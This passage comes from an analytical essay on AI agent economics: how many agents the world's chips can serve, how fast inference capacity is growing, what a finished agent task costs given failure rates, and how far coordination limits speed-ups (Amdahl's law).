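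These figures imply that one rack can serve roughly 800 agents if each has 128,000 tokens of context already in its cache. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the minimum speed users will accept, the rack has about 28.6 milliseconds to generate one token for every agent. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds, and in the remaining 23.6 the rack can move about 4.1 terabytes. The weights account for 0.5 terabytes, which leaves 3.6 terabytes for caches of about 4.5 gigabytes each.

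*Speculative decoding* can raise that number. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so it fetches the weights and caches less often. Epoch AI estimates that good versions make the writing stage about three times as fast when reading from memory is the limit. The rack might then serve around 2,400 agents. It has room for only about 2,900 caches of this size, so storage would soon limit the number of agents too.

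Epoch AI's estimates cover all GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing its token figures by 35 gives the number of agents that could write continuously.

| Input for each 1,000 tokens written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 570 million |
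| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 14 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of agents by a factor of 40. Memory accounts for only part of this drop. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context rereads all of it before writing the next 1,000. The computation needed to read a text grows faster than its length, because the model relates each token to the others. At 25,000 tokens, a rack reaches its computing limit at about 130 simultaneous requests, compared with 870 at 8,000 tokens.

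Most agents instead add to a context they have already read. When an agent tests its code, for example, it adds the result to its context, and the system can reuse the cache for everything before it. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of such workloads in which systems could reuse more than 95% of the input. If every agent kept its 128,000 tokens in the cache, the same 48,000 racks could run about 38 million agents at the 800 per rack calculated above, or perhaps 115 million with speculative decoding. The figure of 14 million is therefore probably too low for agents that work steadily on one task, but more realistic for agents that often drop their context and start again.

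Memory matters most for agents with a cache. They have little new text to read, so the arithmetic units have little to do while the memory is fully occupied. When an agent pauses to wait for a program or a person, it writes nothing, but its cache still takes up space. The system can move the cache to slower memory, but must bring it back before the agent can continue.

These figures are all for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per token, is a significantly larger model. Larger models generally need more memory and arithmetic per agent.

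### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

These calculations assume that each agent runs at 35 tokens a second, and a different speed would change the count dramatically. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, total output was 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, total output was only 804 tokens a second, but each user received 161.

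Making each stream five times as fast therefore cut the number of streams by a factor of about 300 and the total output by a factor of 61. The heavily loaded system was also slower to respond, with nine out of ten users receiving their first token within 9.2 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds on the lightly loaded one. A person might accept a nine-second wait once, but an agent that calls the model a hundred times in a row could spend several minutes waiting.

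Whether a job needs many slow agents or a few fast ones matters for the growth argument. Processing invoices isn't urgent, so a company can run many slow agents on each chip. A research project in which each experiment depends on the last goes faster with a few fast agents, but the same hardware can run far fewer of them. The number of agents would then fall even if the work got done sooner.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, replays records of real coding agents to measure how many a system can run at once without falling below set speeds. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark's requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. That average is close to the middle row of the table above, although the benchmark also accounts for cached text and pauses for tools.

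### How fast capacity is growing

Estimates of the growth in computing capacity range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Some include memory as well as arithmetic, and some count all the chips sold so far rather than only those sold in a given quarter.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
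| Total computing power of all chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Total memory bandwidth, in Epoch AI's May 2026 projection | 4.1-fold | 6 months |
| Output of a fixed model, in the same projection | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity for running agents, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold | 5½ months |

The 3.3-fold figure is from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last row is based on a newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) proposed in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with chip sales and found that 8-bit computing power, a common measure of arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold, while capacity for agents had grown nearly twice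 as much.

The trade publication iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. On that workload, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, although its advantage in arithmetic speed is much smaller. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its arithmetic capacity. Given the uncertainty about sales, there is a 90% probability that the growth figure is between 4.2 and 5.1.

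When Epoch AI checked the index against real runs of the model Kimi K3, the GB300's measured output was about half of what the index predicted. The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for how well current software uses it. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the number of agents would be halved but the growth rate would stay the same. However, software for older chips probably gets closer to the hardware's potential, because engineers have had longer to tune it. If so, part of the 4.6-fold growth had not yet reached users.

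The index's agents each have a context of 262,000 tokens, almost ten times as long as the average request in AA-AgentPerf. For agents with short contexts, the newest chips probably have a smaller advantage, which would make the growth rate lower too.

Growth of 4.6-fold is unlikely to continue. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, according to the iXBT report. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent sales will make up most of it. Arithmetic capacity seems to have reached this point already, as the stock grew 2.6-fold over the year and sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The next generation of chips is also likely to bring a smaller gain. By the index's estimate, the Vera Rubin VR200 will have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, which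 has eight times the capacity of the H200.

So the 3.4-fold rate in the doubling example is a reasonable guide for the next year or two. That is fast exponential growth, and there is no sign in the recent data that the percentage rate is rising.

### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI also estimated how much output people might want by assuming that others will come to use as much as the heaviest users. Reports suggested that some of Apple's software engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees averaged around a million output tokens each per day. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers used as many tokens as the employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

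The chips could supply that at short and medium context lengths. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could supply only 500 million tokens a second, which is enough for the lower figure but not the higher one.

Demand also appears to be growing faster than supply. Google's token count and an estimated count for all providers had both been rising about tenfold a year. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year, so demand that starts at a tenth of supply catches up in just over two years.

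That comparison probably exaggerates the pace, because cached and new text count equally in token totals. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Between February and August 2026, agents' token use there rose 14-fold, while people's rose 2.8-fold. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, and cached tokens accounted for nearly all of agents' growth relative to people. The agents were mostly rereading their own earlier work, which needs much less arithmetic than the totals suggest but still takes memory, the part of the system that such agents exhaust first.

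OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users may not be typical. But Quilici and colleagues also found that long tasks with many steps had come to dominate commercial inference traffic. If that trend continues, the number of agents the world's chips can run is closer to the figures in the lower rows of the table of agents than to the one in the top row, and the second premise becomes harder to meet. A company could still run fifty more agents if it paid enough to outbid other users for the compute.

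The number of tokens or agents is an imprecise measure of demand because both depend on price and model size. When large models are scarce, some users will switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI expects this to be the main effect of a shortage, with the largest models going to uses such as programming that justify a high price. The total number of agents could then keep rising while the number running on frontier models stops growing.

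### Memory, packaging and electricity

Chipmakers cannot quickly produce more chips, even with more money. An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and *advanced packaging*, the process that joins the two closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. A shortage of any one of these delays the finished chip.

Li and Bye consider memory the scarcest of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, one of the main manufacturers, expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Manufacturers are giving priority to HBM for data centres, which helps AI companies but hurts people buying ordinary computers.

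Estimates for 2025 suggest that factories had a little more spare capacity than the talk of bottlenecks implies. Epoch AI compared the world's supply of chip components with what four major chip designers used, and found that these designers almost certainly did not take all the advanced packaging and probably did not take all the HBM. The rest may have gone to other designers, including Chinese companies building up stocks, or it may have sat unused. These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips from company revenues and average prices.

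Other suppliers are adding to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the shipped chips doubled because the new chips were also more powerful.

A finished chip needs a building, cooling, and a connection to a power supply. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI hardware had the computing power of about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City.

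OpenAI's recent growth in computing power has come mostly from more electricity. Epoch AI puts the company's power capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a ninefold increase. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in that time, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million, so more efficient hardware contributed less than a factor of two.

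The power used by the world's AI hardware cannot triple every year for long. If the 10 gigawatts tripled every year, as OpenAI's power capacity did, AI hardware would need 270 gigawatts after three years, more than half of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Companies would be waiting for power stations and transmission lines long before then, since these take much longer to build than chips.

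This limit may affect agents later than other uses of AI, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic. NVIDIA states that a GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as an H200 system, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is the manufacturer's best case, for one model at one speed. Even half that gain would let a data centre that replaced all its H200 chips run ten times as many agents on the same power connection. But each data centre can make this gain only once, and the gain from moving to the next generation looks much smaller.

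Location also limits the supply. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The formula for the number of agents treats the world's chips as a single pool, but a company in a country with few chips has to rent them abroad, which the owners and governments may not allow.

### Why earlier counts disagree

Well before agents were useful, people were estimating how many AI workers chips could run. Their estimates range from about a hundred thousand to several hundred million, mostly because they counted different things and assumed different chips.

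An early method started from the chips needed for training. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate is so high because training takes far more operations than running one copy for a year. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy used 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. If training took 10²⁶ operations, it could run only about 30,000. The method is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on how many operations training and running the AI would take, and nobody knew either number because no such system existed.

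Another approach compares chips with brains. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. If each worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, OpenAI could deploy about 100,000. Epoch AI's preferred method gave about 7 million. Epoch AI warned against concluding that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because many tasks were beyond the models of the time, however much computation they used.

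The brain comparison gives low counts because it assumes each worker needs as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 performs about that many, so one chip equals one worker, and the 15 million H100-equivalents in The Decoder's report equal 15 million workers. Epoch AI's model of token output gives between 4 and 170 agents for each Blackwell chip, depending on context length. A Blackwell chip is more powerful than an H100 by only a small factor, so most of the gap exists because writing 35 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 takes far less computation than the brain comparison assigns to each worker. Neither calculation shows that an agent does as much useful work as a person.

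The estimates also treat speed differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million workers thinking at human speed. Li and Bye count running sessions regardless of speed, and Karnofsky counted copies of a future system that could do whatever a person can. An agent-hour on a 2026 model is worth much less than a year of such a copy's work, so these last two estimates are similar in size mostly by coincidence.

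A thousandfold disagreement corresponds to ten hours of growth while agents double every hour on empty chips, but to more than five and a half years once they have filled the chips and capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

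## What an agent costs and whether its work pays for it

Companies will use chips to run agents only if the agents' work is worth more than it costs. Providers charge by the token, but customers want finished work, such as a program that runs or an invoice paid correctly. Finished work can stay expensive while tokens get cheaper, because customers also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results.

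### The cost of a finished task

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and someone checks every one. The average cost of a finished task is then

cost per finished task = (tokens + tools + checking) / p

where the terms in brackets are the costs of one attempt. If an attempt uses $6 of tokens and $2 of tools, and takes $12 of someone's time to check, it costs $20. A finished task then costs $40 if the agent succeeds half the time and $100 if it succeeds a fifth of the time.

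Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on programming tasks that take a person about an hour. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 to $10. The actual average price depends on how much of the text is cached, since cached text is cheaper to process. Inc. Russia describes a consultancy where 96% of the input to its Claude Code agents was earlier conversation that they were rereading.

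The cost of tools varies even more. Looking up a purchase order costs almost nothing, but an agent that trains models has to rent chips. In PostTrainBench, renting them could cost more than the fees for the model that runs the agent.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the task's length, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR summarises the relationship with a *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own, and agents usually finish much faster than people do (METR, 2026).

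### Ord's argument about long tasks

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but the trend doesn't account for what the agents cost. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the cost of the longest tasks may also be growing exponentially, and faster than the length of those tasks. If so, the best agents are becoming less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable.

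Ord calculated an hourly cost for each model from a METR chart that shows how far the model's time horizon grew as spending on tokens increased. The hourly cost is the cost of attempting a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Past that point, longer tasks cost disproportionately more, until extra spending achieves almost nothing.

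| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same on longer tasks |

For GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. These figures are per attempt, and an agent working at its time horizon fails half the time, so each success costs twice as much. For o3, that comes to $700 an hour, not counting the cost of checking the work.

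Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. Ord calls the evidence for this moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices from those of an older model, so the true costs of those models could be several times lower. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would directly test whether it is rising. The data are much stronger evidence that a given model becomes expensive near its limit than that each generation costs more than the last. Both claims need to be checked on 2026 models.

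### How the failure rate changes during a task

Ord had earlier suggested a simple model of why long tasks fail, in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every point. Its time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The agent has a 1 in 2 chance of finishing a task that lasts one half-life, a 1 in 4 chance if the task lasts two, and a 1 in 16 chance if it lasts four.

A task four half-lives long therefore needs 16 attempts on average. If each attempt runs to the end even after it has failed, the agents do 64 half-lives of work for one success. Stopping each attempt as soon as it goes wrong would reduce that to about 22, but a person or another system would have to monitor the work continuously.

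Dividing the task helps more. Suppose it is split into four pieces, each one half-life long, and someone checks each piece before the next begins. Each piece needs two attempts on average, so the whole task takes an average of eight attempts, or eight half-lives of work.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change as a task proceeds. It gives the chance of success as

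P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and κ describes how the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9. Humans had a value of about 0.37, so a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later.

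The table shows the average number of attempts that each value implies.

| Length of task, in time horizons | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 | Human value (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 246 | 16 | 5.1 |

Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that Hamilton is probably right, and put most models' κ at about 0.6. At that value, a task four horizons long takes about 20 horizons of work instead of 64. Dividing the task into four pieces still reduces the work to eight horizons, but the reduction is much smaller, partly because each piece starts again at the higher early failure rate.

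Hamilton's finding implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, a constant failure rate would mean 99% success on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes. With κ at 0.6, the limit is about 12 seconds. Agents that build other agents need high reliability on many small steps, so their performance on short tasks matters as much as their performance on long ones.

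Neither end of the curve is well measured. Hamilton's model and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, each fitting better for seven of the AI models, yet Ord notes that METR's curve puts the 99% limit about 20 times higher. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the data come from only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Larger AI models fail less often overall, but Hamilton found no sign that they have a lower κ. He warns against reading much into this, because the smaller models failed so early that there was little to measure.

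All of these calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A 50% success rate might instead mean that an agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. Retrying would then be useless, since copies of the same model would make the same mistake. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, so the attempt counts are too low for the hardest tasks and too high for the easy ones.

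### When checking costs more than the agent

Suppose a software task takes an engineer eight hours at $120 an hour, or $960. An agent with a two-hour time horizon can attempt it for $10 per hour of human work replaced, and an engineer can check the result in a tenth of the time the work would take.

| Approach | Average attempts | Agent | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, constant failure rate | 16 | $1,280 | $1,536 | $2,816 |
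| Whole task, κ = 0.6 | 4.9 | $393 | $472 | $865 |
| Four checked pieces | 8 short ones | $160 | $192 | $352 |
| Four checked pieces, agent ten times cheaper | 8 short ones | $16 | $192 | $208 |

In the last row, the agent's price has fallen by 90% but the total cost by only 41%, and checking makes up 92% of what remains. Another tenfold cut in the agent's price would save $14. The cost of checking is mostly wages, which do not fall when tokens get cheaper.

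Even an agent that costs nothing to run can take up more of an engineer's time than it saves. If checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time the work would, the agent has to succeed in more than a tenth of its attempts to save time. The agent in the first row falls short of that, succeeding in only one attempt out of 16.

The four pieces would also cost more in practice than they do here, because an engineer has to divide the task, write instructions for each piece, and make sure the finished pieces fit together. About five hours of that work would cancel the saving. Some tasks can't be divided this way because nobody can judge an early decision until the rest of the work is done.

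Automatic tests remove most of the cost of checking an agent's work, which is one reason programming and invoice matching suit agents well. In other fields, whoever checks the work often has to correct it too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

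### Why bills rise while prices fall

In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. The cost includes all the tokens a model uses, so a model with a lower price per token doesn't count as cheaper if it needs enough extra tokens to cancel the saving.

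The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman themselves caution that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that users don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

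These findings are compatible with Ord's because he looked at the most capable models, while Emberson and Roodman held performance constant. If o3's cost of $350 an hour fell by 66% in three months, it would reach $119, just under the human engineer's rate. At the slower rates of decline in *The Price of Progress*, reaching that price would take six to eight months. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a similar reply from Epoch AI to Ord's argument that expensive inference would be a lasting burden.

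So Ord's argument probably describes a delay between when an agent can do a task and when it is worth paying for. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the delay would lengthen by about 11 months for every tenfold increase in the hourly cost at which a new generation starts. That estimate is optimistic for agents because the benchmarks consist of short questions marked automatically. Their prices leave out the cost of failed eight-hour attempts and of an engineer to check the work.

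Total bills can rise even as the price of a given task falls, because users rarely keep buying the same work. A developer who spent $100 on one-hour tasks last year could now buy the same work for about $8. If the developer instead gives a newer model the same number of eight-hour tasks and pays last year's hourly rate, the bill is $800.

Until the summer of 2026, this effect was clearly the stronger one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Then some customers' spending levelled off. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July, but by only 1.5% across August and September.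 In October they spent 1.65% more than in September, although the average price per token had fallen by 21%. They were using more AI, but only about enough to offset the lower prices. Three months of data from one payments company is limited evidence, but falling prices clearly do not guarantee rising revenue.

### Why price falls and chip growth overlap

The 13-fold fall in prices and the 3.4-fold growth in inference capacity both partly reflect better chips, so multiplying them to get a 44-fold yearly increase in the AI work the world could run would count those chips twice. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. If chip buyers pass all of this improvement on to users, hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the price fall, which leaves a factor of about 8.7 for everything else.

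The rest includes smaller models that match older ones, better software for running them, and thinner profit margins. Smaller models and better software free up chips for more agents, but thinner margins lower the price without freeing any.

### What agents cost their users in 2026

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents. According to the company's November report on research acceleration, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay the $120-an-hour engineer for 20 hours, and it is eight times the daily spending limit reported for some software engineers at Apple. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring.

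The list price overstates what OpenAI pays to run the agents, because it includes OpenAI's profit. But if customers are waiting for the same chips, the list price is roughly the revenue OpenAI gives up by using the chips itself. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI thinks its researchers' agents are worth a great deal. It is weaker evidence of what agents are worth to other companies, few of which have work as valuable as building the next frontier model.

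Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI. In a shortage, the cost of running an agent depends on what other users would pay for the chip, and can rise well above the cost of making and powering the chip. Providers that rent their chips must either pass on higher rents or ration access, for example with usage limits, slower responses, or restrictions on their strongest models. Rationing also hurts users, because an agent that has to wait finishes less work. Memory prices are likely to add to the problem, since Micron expects its customers to pay more for memory in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

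The cost of personal agents is harder to justify than that of researchers' agents, because personal agents may run all day while doing little that anyone would pay for. An assistant that checks its owner's inbox every five minutes, rereading 50,000 tokens of context each time, makes 288 checks and reads 14.4 million tokens a day. At an assumed 50 cents per million cached tokens, that costs $7.20 a day, or about $216 a month, even if most checks find nothing new. A provider that charged a flat fee of $20 a month would be selling those tokens at less than a tenth of their list price.

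A better scaffold can fix much of this by having an ordinary program watch the inbox and start the model only when a message arrives. With 20 messages a day, the same assistant would cost about $15 a month. But this saves money by running the agent less, while growth in the number of agents requires running agents more.

### When agents can pay for more agents

Agents can finance their own growth if they earn more than they cost and their owner invests the surplus in more of them. If each agent earns v an hour, costs c an hour to run, and needs K of capital, mostly for its share of the chips, the population grows at a rate of

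growth per hour = (v − c) / K

With a surplus of 10 cents an hour and $1,000 of capital, the population grows by 0.01% an hour and doubles in about 6,900 hours, or nine and a half months. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows a little faster, doubling about every nine months.

A surplus of 10 cents seems tiny next to an engineer's wage, so self-financing growth might look easy. The other assumptions are more demanding.

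- *Capital.* Epoch AI puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, a rack of 72 costs $2.9 million. Spread over the 800 to 2,400 long-context agents that such a rack might run, that is $1,200 to $3,600 each, before the cost of the building and power supply. At $3,600, the doubling time rises to almost three years.
- *Wear.* If chips lose a fifth of their value each year and c leaves this out, the doubling time rises from nine and a half months to about twelve.
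- *Idle time.* The formula assumes paid work for all 168 hours of the week. An agent with only 40 hours of paid work, and no costs when idle, would take about 40 months to double.

Agents' idle time looks like a problem. If agents worked around the clock, about 14% of their token use would fall on a Sunday. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Other customers could use the chips at night and on Sundays, but only if they have work worth the price.

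Growth also changes v and c. Any company can copy a profitable agent or build a similar one within hours. Fifty firms that offer the same invoicing agent will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. All those agents also need chips, so chip owners can charge more.

When margins are thin, small changes in earnings or costs can stop the growth. Suppose an agent earns $1.00 an hour and costs 90 cents. A 5% fall in earnings halves the surplus, so doubling takes twice as long, 19 months. If costs rise by 10% instead, the surplus is one cent and doubling takes about eight years.

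When this happens, the surplus goes to customers, because competition lowers prices, and to the companies that own chips or make memory, because these are scarce. Chip owners may well reinvest their share in more chips, so the industry can keep growing from its own earnings even when the firms that run agents make almost no profit. Customers are less likely to spend what they save on more agents.

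### The revenue that would justify the chips

OpenAI describes its business as a loop of this kind. In a passage quoted in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, it wrote that revenue pays for more compute, which leads to better models and then more revenue, so "the cycle compounds".

The loop does not yet pay for itself. Freedom Bunker, citing the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, and the company was struggling to raise another $20 billion from investors. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, with a quarterly loss of $567 million. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year. That Anthropic almost breaks even while expanding so fast is the best evidence so far for self-financing growth. However, it rents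 much of its capacity from companies that put up the capital, and they will recover it only if they keep collecting rent for years.

Chat alone probably can't bring in that revenue. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* considers a scenario with 5 trillion chat queries a year, which would bring model providers about $27 billion. If computing costs fell another 1,000-fold over ten years, serving those queries could cost less than $1 billion a year, far too little spending to justify the data centres. The investment therefore depends on uses that need much more compute, and agents are the main candidate.

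Li and Bye calculated that the agents would have to bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, assuming that only 20% of the compute produced from 2025 to 2027 would serve paying customers, at current prices. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow about 11-fold a year from its August level to reach the lower figure by then, and 19-fold a year to reach the higher one. Other companies will earn part of the money, but these two are large enough for the comparison to be useful. OpenAI has told investors to expect much slower growth, with revenue tripling in 2027 to $105 billion, according to Freedom Bunker.

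Li and Bye's figures also imply a price for each hour of work. A fifth of their 33 million to 170 million frontier agents, running all year, would supply roughly 58 billion to 300 billion agent-hours. Customers would have to pay between $9 and $90 per hour, depending on how the two ranges are paired. Many agents doing an engineer's work can earn that much, but an agent that processes invoices probably can't once several companies offer one.

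The estimate depends on current prices. If providers cut prices without getting more work out of each chip, revenue falls in proportion. If more efficient models allow the cuts, each chip can serve more customers. Revenue may then hold up, but only if those customers exist and buyers find several times as much worthwhile work for agents every year.

If agents earned too little to pay for the chips they run on, the owners would still rent out the chips at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep, because they would have already paid for them. Agents would become cheaper and more numerous for a while, and investors would lose money. The next generation of chips would then be hard to finance, and growth in the number of agents would slow to the rate their earnings could support.

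## Whether twice as many agents do twice as much work

Agents that pay for more agents keep multiplying only if the new ones get as much done as the old ones. New agents usually do get as much done when the jobs are separate, such as processing invoices, until the invoices run out or the people who approve unusual payments fall behind.

Twice as many agents rarely finish a joint project in half the time. Some steps must wait for others, and somebody has to fit the parts together into a single result, such as a program, a proof or a legal brief.

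### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the most that n agents can speed up a project when they can divide only a share p of the work:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and any number of agents could share 95 days of that work. With 100 agents, the shared part takes just under a day and the other five days of work still take five days, so the project finishes about 17 times faster. Adding another 100 agents would save less than half a day. No number of agents can finish in under five days, so the project can never finish more than 20 times faster.

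| Share of the work that agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

The same arithmetic applies when AI makes part of the work faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) calculates that if 40% of scientific work became 90 times faster, science as a whole would speed up by only about 65%. Duraisamy calls this a simplistic analysis.

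Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but agents can also work on separate projects. A company with 1,000 agents and 100 projects like the one above could put ten agents on each and run all 100 at once, each 6.9 times as fast as with one agent. That is about 35 times as much work as it would get by putting all 1,000 agents on one project at a time. Premise 4 is therefore easier to meet where there are many projects than where all the work depends on one result, such as the next frontier model.

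The law also overestimates the speedup, because it assumes that dividing the work takes no time. Suppose each agent on the 100-day project adds about 15 minutes of coordination that everyone has to wait for. The project then finishes fastest, in seven days, with about 97 agents. With 1,000 agents it takes 15 days, slightly longer than with ten.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, so doubling a team of eight would more than double the cost. A larger team might still finish sooner, which these figures don't measure.

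### How teams lose work

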